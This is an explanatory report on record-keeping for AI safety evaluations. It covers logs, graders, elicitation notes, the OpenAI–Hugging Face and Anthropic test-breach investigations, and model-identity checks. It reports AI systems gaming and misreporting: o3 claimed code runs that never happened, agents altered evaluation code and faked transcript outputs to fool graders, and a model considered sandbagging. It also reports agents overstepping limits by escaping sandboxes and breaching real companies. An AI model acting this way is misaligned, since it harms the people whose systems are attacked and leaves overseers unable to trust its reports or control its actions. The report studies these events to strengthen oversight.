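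Errors can make scores too low as well as too high. On some benchmarks, mistakes in using tools accounted for more than half of all failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often raised performance by more than 10%. In their own case study of the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent deals with simulated customers, Kirgis and colleagues found that flawed and ambiguous tasks had caused one measure, pass^5, to understate frontier agents' ability by nearly 50%. Pass^5 gives credit for a task only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts.

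Transcripts also show harm that a score does not capture. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting a branch of the code both score zero. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes checking τ-bench transcripts for broken rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common failure for every model, which the accuracy scores had not shown. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which the agent charged or refunded more than double the correct amount.

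Mistaking a refusal for inability may be the most serious error in a safety evaluation, because it makes a dangerous model appear weak. Dubois and colleagues checked their Cybench results because the scores were unexpectedly low. In several transcripts, the agent had declined a key step as "too dangerous" or given up halfway. They searched for words such as "sorry" and "not able", but the models refused in such varied language that the search missed clear cases, so somebody had to read the transcripts to find out what to look for.

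Most of these cases come from people who were looking for problems, so they don't show how often scores are misleading. Several of the researchers also work for organisations that make log-analysis software, including UK AISI and Apollo Research. But anyone can check a published transcript, and a few confirmed cases are enough to show that a score alone can't rule these problems out. However, a model may recognise a test without saying so, as the International Network points out, and reading the transcript can't then establish whether it did.

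### Keeping a record of the grader

The grader in the fictional test is a simple program that looks for a string. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use a second AI model instead. Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging the grader's input, rubric (scoring instructions) and decision, because some AI graders give different verdicts on the same answer. The International Network also tells evaluators to keep both the grader's logs and the tested model's.

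Conventional graders can also make mistakes. A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Kirgis and colleagues. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the accepted answer ranges were too narrow, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The Princeton researchers found that a wrong answer key could also make an agent look overconfident by marking its correct answers wrong. When they removed the tasks with known grading errors, almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own success.

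An AI grader's mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare, as harmful behaviour often is. Suppose a model lies in 10 of 1,000 conversations, and the grader catches 95% of the lies but wrongly flags 5% of the honest conversations. It will flag about 9.5 lies and 49.5 honest conversations, so the reported rate of lying will be 5.9%, almost six times the true rate. If the model lied in 400 of the conversations, the reported rate would be 41%, which is close enough to the true 40% for most purposes.

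Staff can correct for the grader's errors if they have checked some conversations themselves. The International Network mentions one method, prediction-powered inference, which combines many AI verdicts with a smaller number of human ones. In its simplest form, an analyst takes the grader's average over all the conversations and adds the average difference (human minus AI) between the verdicts on a random sample. If the grader's rate in the sample is 4.9 points above the human rate, an overall rate of 5.9% becomes 1.0%. With 200 checked conversations, the corrected figure would still be uncertain by about three points either way. The record should therefore contain the human verdicts and how staff chose the sample, along with the grader's model version and rubric. If the grader's provider later withdraws that model, nobody can recreate its verdicts.

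### What people have to write themselves

Elicitation, or bringing out a model's full ability, involves many small decisions that leave little trace in a log. The International Network asks evaluators to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, including settings they tried and dropped. For the fictional test, a useful note might read: "Prompt 6 to 7: told the model it can abandon a route that isn't working. Pilot score rose from 31% to 38%. Kept." The team should also list the tasks it used for tuning. The network recommends keeping these separate from the tasks used for the final score, since a prompt may fit the tasks it was tuned on unusually well.

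The reason a team stopped testing can change what a result means. Suppose a team stops revising its prompt when the model scores 40%. If the last four changes made no difference, 40% is probably close to the highest score this approach can reach. If the last change added seven points and the team stopped because the release meeting was the next morning, the highest score may be well above 50%. The logs of the final run would look the same in both cases, but one sentence written that day by the person who decided to stop would distinguish them.

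Human red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, is harder to record than an automated test. The software may save the conversations, if the testers use an account that keeps them, but it won't save the testers' expertise, their instructions, the hours they spent, what they read beforehand or the ideas they didn't have time to try. "Red-teamers found no way past the safeguards" could describe an afternoon's work by two generalists or a month's work by twenty virologists. Each tester should write a short note at the end of a session, before hearing what the others found, and list the failed approaches as well as any that worked.

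Committees that write minutes by consensus tend to leave out dissent. Two sentences in the fictional company's minutes would have preserved Okafor's objection: "Okafor asked for the twelve crashed tasks to be rerun before release. The chair declined." The minutes should also include the chair's reason and whether Okafor then agreed to the release or still objected.

The record of the approval should include who approved the release, when, the exact version of the report they had read, and any conditions. A condition such as "release only with the classifiers on" can easily be forgotten between the meeting and the launch. It also helps to write down which risks the company knowingly accepted. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observes that thorough documentation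 makes it easier for others to examine an organisation's decisions to accept, avoid or reduce risks.

### Summaries written by models

An engineer can ask an AI agent to run an evaluation and write up what happened, or accept the summary that an agent produces at the end of a task. The model writes either document after the last step, when it already has the outcome, using whatever text is still in its context. In a long task, the software may have condensed or dropped the early steps. The harness's log is the better record, even if the model writes its summary within seconds of finishing.

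A model's account can also include things that did not happen. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code, yet it often told users that it had run code, and in one case claimed to have done so on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users questioned these claims, it often invented more details to defend them. A reader with only the model's account might have believed it, but the log contained no tool call.

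o3 is an old model by now, and its rate of false claims says little about current ones. Developers still test for the problem, however. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists, among the evaluations in the GPT-6.2 system cards, tests of whether models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that kept them from finishing a task. An evaluation that crashes halfway is just such an obstacle. An agent running the fictional test might write "All 200 tasks ran" when the log contains 60 errors.

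A model's reasoning, the working text it produces before an answer, is more useful than its summary because the harness saves the reasoning at each step. The reasoning can reveal a plan the model never acted on, as when o3 considered doing badly on purpose. But it is only a record of the text the model produced, so it doesn't prove that the model acted for the reasons it gave.

AI-written summaries are still useful, since nobody can read 1,000 long transcripts before a meeting. A team that uses one should label it as AI-written, name the model, list the files the model was given, and never let the summary replace the transcripts. Each claim should cite a place in the log so that a person can check a sample of the claims.

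### Current guidance and its cost

Most official guidance is new and voluntary, and it covers only part of a developer's testing. NIST published a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026 and, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers tests that software runs and scores. According to the Princeton researchers, it says evaluators should document a test's settings, track their results, look for bugs and consider reporting results for individual tasks. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but the researchers want NIST to call it a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluation of agents.

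The International Network's guide builds on the NIST draft and is more specific about logs. But it doesn't cover red-teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps people with a task. It also leaves the special problems of testing agents to other documents, although it says that many of its practices apply to testing agents.

In November 2026 the developer Anthropic published its own advice on designing, running and reporting tests, *Building strong safety evaluations*. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company recommends checking AI graders against human experts, stating the statistical uncertainty and documenting test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. These points largely agree with the International Network's. Anthropic bases its recommendations on its own experience, and NIST says much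 the same of AI 800-2, so the agreement reflects professional judgment more than experiments testing which records work best.

NIST AI 300-1, a draft by Amironesei and Dunietz, advises organisations to document a model throughout its life instead of waiting until it is nearly complete. It says staff should summarise their technical work as they do it, and might save partial internal documents at milestones for somebody else to combine later. It also suggests appointing a "documentarian" to coordinate the documentation, while leaving the experts to describe their own work. This advice fits the evidence on memory and hindsight, because each expert writes before the outcome is known.

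The same draft acknowledges that continuous documentation takes more resources and complicates people's work, and warns that an unmanageable process can compromise the documentation altogether. It covers public documents about models and datasets. Its template for models has only one required field, which identifies the model, and the field for evaluation results is optional. Its definition of a model excludes classifiers that filter a model's output, so a company could complete the template without mentioning the safeguards it tested.

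The main constraint is people's time, because storage is fairly cheap. If all 1,000 attempts in the fictional test used their full 2 million tokens, at roughly four bytes each, the transcripts would take up about 8 gigabytes and years to read. A developer can therefore have software fill in every field it can and ask people only for the rest, mostly a few sentences at each decision. A form with forty boxes would encourage the backfilling described earlier.

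### Where to capture logs and who can write to them

The tested model should not be able to change its own log. Kirgis and colleagues cite METR's finding that agents have modified evaluation code so that it reported success whatever they had done. A model with a command line could also alter a log stored in the environment where it works. The harness should therefore send each entry to storage outside that environment as soon as the event happens. This also saves the record if the environment crashes.

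Recording the same events in more than one place makes gaps easier to find. The gateway that passes requests to the model can count the calls, the harness can save the transcript, and equipment at the edge of the test environment can record network traffic. If the gateway counted six calls and the transcript contains five, the transcript is missing a call. A record of traffic to a real website would reveal a wrong network setting even if the environment was labelled as isolated in the harness, the prompt and the configuration file.

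During a run, only the harness should be able to write transcripts. The grader should be able to add scores but not change the transcripts, and staff should add notes and corrections under their own names. Nobody who runs or reviews tests should be able to overwrite or delete an earlier entry, and somebody outside the evaluation team should control the storage. A later section explains how to detect changes made by whoever controls the storage.

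Analysts often need to clean logs before they can use them. Dubois and colleagues, for example, removed incomplete runs and standardised the scores in a separate database drawn from their main archive. This is the right arrangement, because cleaning the only copy of the fictional log could permanently erase the 60 failed attempts. Some logs also contain personal information or detailed answers about weapons, so the team may have to restrict who can read them. An auditor will still need access to the originals, since a cleaned copy won't show what the analyst removed.

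## Reconstructing past tests: cases from 2025 and 2026

In three cases from 2025 and 2026, a developer reviewed its own testing after something had gone wrong and published what it found. These cases are not a representative sample, because poor records of a test with no visible consequences would probably never become public, and a developer that never searched its old logs would have nothing to disclose. The cases are still useful because each company had to rely on what its software and staff had saved at the time.

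### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

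OpenAI published two accounts that week. In the first, which a user copied to the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term user feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the review before release. The automated tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it.

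Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model, in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. OpenAI gave the good scores more weight than a few people's impressions and released the model.

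Parts of this account are easy to believe, since a company gains little by admitting that it overruled its own testers. OpenAI also does not claim that the testers had identified the problem. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, concluded that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. He may be right, but he was relying on OpenAI's version of what the testers had told it.

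That version quotes one word from the testers and includes none of their notes. A reader can't tell how many testers had misgivings, how strong the misgivings were, or whether anyone wrote them down before the release. OpenAI now thinks the testers were "hinting at something important", but it made that judgment after the update had failed, when hindsight could make a vague remark look like a warning. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had said that all five felt off, OpenAI could have learned very little from the remark. Their notes on the other four would help show whether they had.

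OpenAI has since promised to let impressions like these block a launch even when the test results are good, so the wording of a tester's note now matters much more. If a tester writes only "felt slightly off", a release committee has almost nothing to discuss. Others can try to reproduce the problem if the note is more specific, such as "it praised a business plan that I had made obviously bad".

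### Early signs of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the AI agents taking the test from the internet and from each other, but the agents got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

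OpenAI's technical report of 26 August ends with a long table of events, timed to the minute. The table begins on 20 April, almost three months before the break-in, when an agent first wrote a file to a shared service that supplied software packages. OpenAI almost certainly needed detailed logs from the time to compile it, but staff pieced together most of the events later. The report describes far fewer occasions when somebody noticed something before the link to Hugging Face became clear.

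| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | No action reported |
| 27 June | An alert led them to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, they found that the package service had an unauthorised administrator-level user | Took the service offline, rebuilt it, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
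| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert pointed to unusual activity in research systems | Traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test |
| 20 July | Evidence from the two companies' investigations matched | Told Hugging Face and began wider containment |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several of the early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. Responders had already found the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of its existence or importance on 5 and 6 July. The company resumed testing the next day.

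OpenAI reports the advice of 27 June but not the reasons for it. The on-call staff may have thought the behaviour was harmless, or they may have recognised a problem and believed somebody else was dealing with it. These explanations call for different remedies, and a short note written that day would show which one is right.

The last piece of evidence came from Hugging Face's records. While investigating the alert of 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI's systems had saved plenty of evidence by then, but its staff had not connected it with a break-in announced four days earlier.

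OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after learning what the agents had done, and the outside investigators did not check it.

OpenAI published its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026) on 21 July and added dated updates at the top on 29 July and 26 August. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists some of the changes to the company's account. For instance, OpenAI reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, and later said that its model Astra was not involved. The August report adds that a different model from Astra's family took part in a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Dubach argues that such revisions are acceptable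 as long as the company dates them, since readers can then see what it knew at each stage. The rules for late entries in medicine and auditing have the same purpose.

### What the outside investigators saw

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what material the researchers had at each stage and how far they could rely on it.

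| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Estimated share of relevant activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Searched for signs of steps in the intrusion | Not yet known |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | As before | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | Added those that matched a simple search for the message board | A little over 90% |

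The researchers could estimate these shares because they had a second record of the same events. OpenAI had given them a copy of the agents' main message board, with about 1.2 million entries. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They found transcripts for only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25% of them. After allowing for missed matches, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%. With the larger set of transcripts, the researchers traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and matched six of the other seven to an agent.

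The first set of 285 transcripts left out most of the activity, even if every transcript in it was genuine and unedited. Searching for signs of an intrusion is a sensible way to find the worst behaviour quickly, but it can't establish how common that behaviour was.

Getting the larger set also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. On 3 August the researchers proposed a broader collection, but said they could go ahead without it if they described the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying that assembling the data would take a lot of extra time. It reversed this decision on 12 August, after the researchers warned in a draft that they might be missing important events. On the third visit, the researchers learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also realized that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was an agent's name and not, as they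 had thought, a stage in one of the agents' projects.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the later dates. OpenAI excluded the agents' earlier behaviour in training, the attack on its own systems and the quality of its response. The public therefore has little besides OpenAI's own account of the warnings of May and June and what staff did about them.

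Under the agreement, OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 of them verbatim. They state that the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions.

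A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The researchers found OpenAI's staff forthcoming, and the company supplied the data that exposed the gaps in its first selection. Even so, the terms make their report much better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI.

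### What the records could not settle

Even the larger set of transcripts left some basic facts uncertain, including when events happened. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, which would have been unnecessary if the harness had saved a time with every action. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, the worst estimate was off by about nine hours, and because the known times tend to cluster, the test is a weak check on estimates in long stretches without a known time.

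Other information was lost when an agent's computing environment reset, which erased the most recent part of its transcript. The researchers estimate that these resets removed 3% to 4% of the relevant activity. Some transcripts also end too early, because a large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The researchers never found out why. OpenAI made the copy of the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the underlying system to edit or delete messages. The researchers think significant changes are unlikely, but they can't rule them out.

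The two reports' accounts of whether agents corrupted the transcripts are hard to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked a tool's output. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their records, but says that no attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors.

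Both statements could be true if they refer to different files. But the researchers thought they had the real transcripts, and guessed that a model grading the agents would have read the same ones. OpenAI had reviewed drafts of the researchers' report, but they had not seen OpenAI's before it came out. OpenAI could resolve the question by identifying the logs it meant and comparing them with the 96 transcripts. The two reports agree that the agents were mainly trying to deceive an automated grader, and that there was little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

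OpenAI and the researchers also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to the test. The researchers think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, since many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. As part of their evidence, the researchers had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scoring system and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labelled the scoring system as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate. The records are strong evidence that both motives were common, but weaker evidence of which mattered more.

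The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One copy overlooked a large amount of data when drafting a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's misleading message to Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive. The researchers caught these errors and expect there are others. They did not notice the model lying but are not confident they would have. They also say they could not have covered so much material in six days without the model.

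They also could not rerun the test to clarify transcripts that were incomplete or hard to interpret. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and not even its own researchers could use it. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company.

### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to review its past evaluations. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), the earliest incidents dated from April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed.

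Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. All three incidents involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluator. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* puts the number of affected runs at six, or about one in 23,500.

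Occasional spot checks would probably have missed something this rare. A reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Only an automated search of every run, or a network alarm triggered when the model contacted the outside world, could realistically have found them. Anthropic's transcripts were complete enough for such a search to succeed within nine days. They had apparently been just as searchable in the spring, but nobody had yet looked for this problem.

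PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) says the search was specifically for models that had reached the internet from inside test environments. It might have missed a model that misused access it was supposed to have, as happened in the UK AISI tests described earlier. The three incidents in the July disclosure are therefore only the ones this search found. Anthropic said at the time that it would update the post if details changed.

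Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype. He writes that each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. An outside investigator could check that description by reading all six transcripts in full, which was impossible with OpenAI's 1,300. Confirming that there were only six would be much harder, because the investigator would need access to all 141,006 runs and have to repeat the search. Irregular and the three organisations may also hold logs, and comparing them with Anthropic's could reveal a missing incident, as the message board revealed missing transcripts at OpenAI.

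### Delay and dependence on the developer

The delay between an event and its discovery depends on where one starts counting.

| Case | Delay before the developer recognised the problem | What prompted the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy update | Three days from the start of the rollout; longer from the testers' first doubts | The model's behaviour with the public |
| Hugging Face | Nine days from the start of the break-in; about eight weeks from the first sighting of the message board | An internal alert, then contact with Hugging Face |
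| Anthropic's evaluations | About three months for the earliest incidents | OpenAI's disclosure |

In the two cases involving agents, software had saved most of what the developer later needed. More detailed transcripts would have helped OpenAI's researchers establish times and fill in missing passages, but would not have led anyone to read the transcripts sooner. OpenAI's responders saw part of the problem in June, and a clear procedure for passing on their findings might have helped more than any further logging. The sycophancy update is different because no evaluation measured the behaviour. The only early evidence was the testers' impressions, which were useful only as far as somebody had written them down or remembered them.

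People outside the companies saw very little of this evidence. For the sycophancy update and Anthropic's incidents, the published accounts depend on which records the developer chose and how it interpreted them. Three researchers saw far more of the Hugging Face evidence. OpenAI's first selection covered less than a third of the relevant activity, though there is no sign that anyone chose it to mislead. The researchers found the gap by checking the selection against a second source, also supplied by OpenAI. Readers of the other two accounts have no such source, so the researchers' experience is a reason for caution about those accounts.

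## Whether the tested model is the released model

The fictional company tested checkpoint 41800, but its system card gives only a product name, and customers use whatever the company's servers are running that day. Before applying the 40% figure to the product, a reader needs to know how the product differs from the checkpoint.

Several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra shared one name, whereas Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that have identical weights but different safeguards. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead. Somebody who asks Fable 5.1 to attack a network will therefore probably get an answer from Opus 4.8, so Anthropic reports no cyber capability results for Fable 5.1.

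A product can also change while its weights stay the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts (standing instructions to the model) reached users of Grok on X. In the same year, Claude's answers were degraded for weeks before anyone detected the faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure that caused this. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

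### Exact identity and functional equivalence

Two models are identical if they have the same weights and configuration, including the system prompt, safeguards, numerical precision and serving software. They are functionally equivalent if no difference between them matters to the risk in question. For example, a late change might make a model more flattering without affecting its hacking ability. The old and new versions would then be equivalent for a test of network intrusion but not for a test of sycophancy.

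Testing the exact model that will be released isn't always desirable, because developers use versions that refuse less for capability tests and don't release them. In those cases, the record has to show how the tested and released versions are related, and the reader has to judge whether reducing refusals changed anything else.

### Three cases

OpenAI ran its preparedness evaluations, which test for severe risks, on near-final versions of its reasoning model o1. Critics objected that it had not run some of them on the final version. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CNBC that the later variations were minor, would not have caused significant jumps in intelligence or reasoning, and so did not require more tests. NBC Los Angeles, which carried the story, also reports that he admitted OpenAI had missed an opportunity to explain the difference more clearly.

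According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee called testing intermediate checkpoints bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI may well be right about o1, but outsiders cannot check descriptions such as "minor" and "nearly identical". OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, for a later model, lists a near-final checkpoint among the versions tested. It warns that performance in production may vary with system updates, final parameters and the system prompt, but does not give the size of the difference.

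The gap was larger when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. LMArena is a public leaderboard where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Meta's announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), said that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick scored 1417 there. Meta released the weights of a different version to the public. In a statement that Willison reposted, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters.

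LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. They showed longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

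The leaderboard measures voters' preferences, not safety, but the case shows that tuning can substantially change a model's results even when its name barely changes. LMArena could test the released version because Meta had published its weights. With a closed model, outsiders have to rely on the developer's description.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more informative. It reports results from the final snapshots (Anthropic's word for checkpoints) by default and describes several exceptions.

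| Evaluation | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Automated tests related to novel biological weapons | Final Mythos 5.1 |
| Automated tests related to known biological weapons | Several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, without safeguards |
| Expert red-teaming and other human-run biological and chemical tests | Generally the earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Cyber capability tests | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off |

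However, the card is inconsistent. Two pages before describing the earlier snapshot, it wrongly states that all the evaluations in that part of the card used the final one. It also calls the earlier snapshot "representative" without giving evidence in the same passage.

The difference could matter because Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace rare experts in developing novel weapons rests partly on weaknesses that red-teamers observed. Anthropic suspects these weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, the released model is more capable than the one the red-teamers used. Anthropic says it readily observed similar weaknesses in the final model, and that the problem modestly reduces its confidence. This admission is credible because it weakens the company's own case for release, but readers can't tell how large the effect was.

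### Hashes and model signing

If the company records the hash of checkpoint 41800 on the day of the test, an auditor with access to the released weights can compare hashes to determine whether they are the ones tested.

A difference between two models' hashes reveals very little about how differently the models behave. If one of a model's billions of weights is 0.5, stored in 32 bits, flipping the last bit changes it to about 0.50000006. This would almost certainly make no noticeable difference to the model's behaviour, but the hash would be completely different. Compressing the weights from 16 bits to 8 also changes the hash, whether the model's abilities barely change or fall sharply, and so does training the model on hacking for a month.

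Two products can also differ even when the hashes of their weights match. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so a hash of the weights cannot distinguish the public product from the one with relaxed safeguards. The record also needs hashes of the system prompt, the safeguard settings and the other configuration files. But even with those, an outsider cannot compute the hash of a model running on somebody else's servers. A later section covers hardware that can prove which model ran.

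Model signing adds proof of who vouched for the files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format. The signing program lists every file in a bundle, such as weights, configuration files and datasets, with its hash. It then signs the whole list with the developer's private key, a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the files still match their hashes.

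Some methods tie the signature to an account instead of a long-lived key. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the command for verifying a model takes as inputs the signer's claimed identity and the service that confirms it. A reader could then check that the evaluation team signed the tested bundle and the release team signed the released one.

A valid signature shows that the key holder signed the files and that they have not changed since, but it doesn't show that anyone tested them. Maruseac and colleagues plan to let signed bundles carry more information, including the model version and the hardware used. A developer could also sign a statement that links the hash of the tested bundle to the hash of the run log.

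### Comparing models by their answers

An auditor who can't get access to the weights can compare the models' answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a statistical test for customers who reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests. The test compares answers from the API with answers from a trusted reference copy.

1. Choose a set of prompts. In the main experiments, the researchers took 25 random passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
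2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from each source, with the same settings. Even two identical models will give different answers.
3. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. With answers of up to 50 tokens, the count runs from 0 to 50.
4. Average these counts for pairs within the reference, pairs within the API, and pairs with one answer from each. Add the two within-source averages and subtract twice the mixed average.
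5. Estimate how large this number would be by chance. One method is to shuffle the answers between the two sources many times and repeat the calculation. If the real number is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the models differ.

For example, suppose reference answers match each other at 12 positions on average, API answers match each other at 14, and mixed pairs match at 11. The result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If both sources served the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. The statistic estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions.

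Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had compressed or watermarked (altered so that software can recognise their output). Its median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. This may be an advantage for a reader concerned with safety, since rounding weights to 16 bits rarely matters.

The researchers then applied the test to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. A service failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, and 11 of the 31 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, and all of its services passed. The researchers say they did not share the results with any provider before publication.

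A safety team could use the same method without giving anyone its weights. Before release, it could run 25 fixed prompts ten times each on the final tested version and save the answers and settings. An auditor could later send the same prompts to the product and compare the answers. She would have to trust that the saved answers were genuine. The safeguards and system prompt would also have to match, or the test might detect differences in those rather than in the model.

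A failed test does not show that a difference matters. On a set of coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between how much two services' answers differed and how much their accuracy differed (R² = 0.39). Passing also doesn't prove that two models are equivalent, because a model that behaved differently only when a request contained a particular phrase would pass if none of the 25 prompts contained it.

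### More sensitive and more tolerant tests

Some researchers have since made such tests more sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change to the weights can break the tie and visibly change the answers. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the model's output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services over more than four months, using the token probabilities that some providers report. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. Two providers replied that they could not share details.

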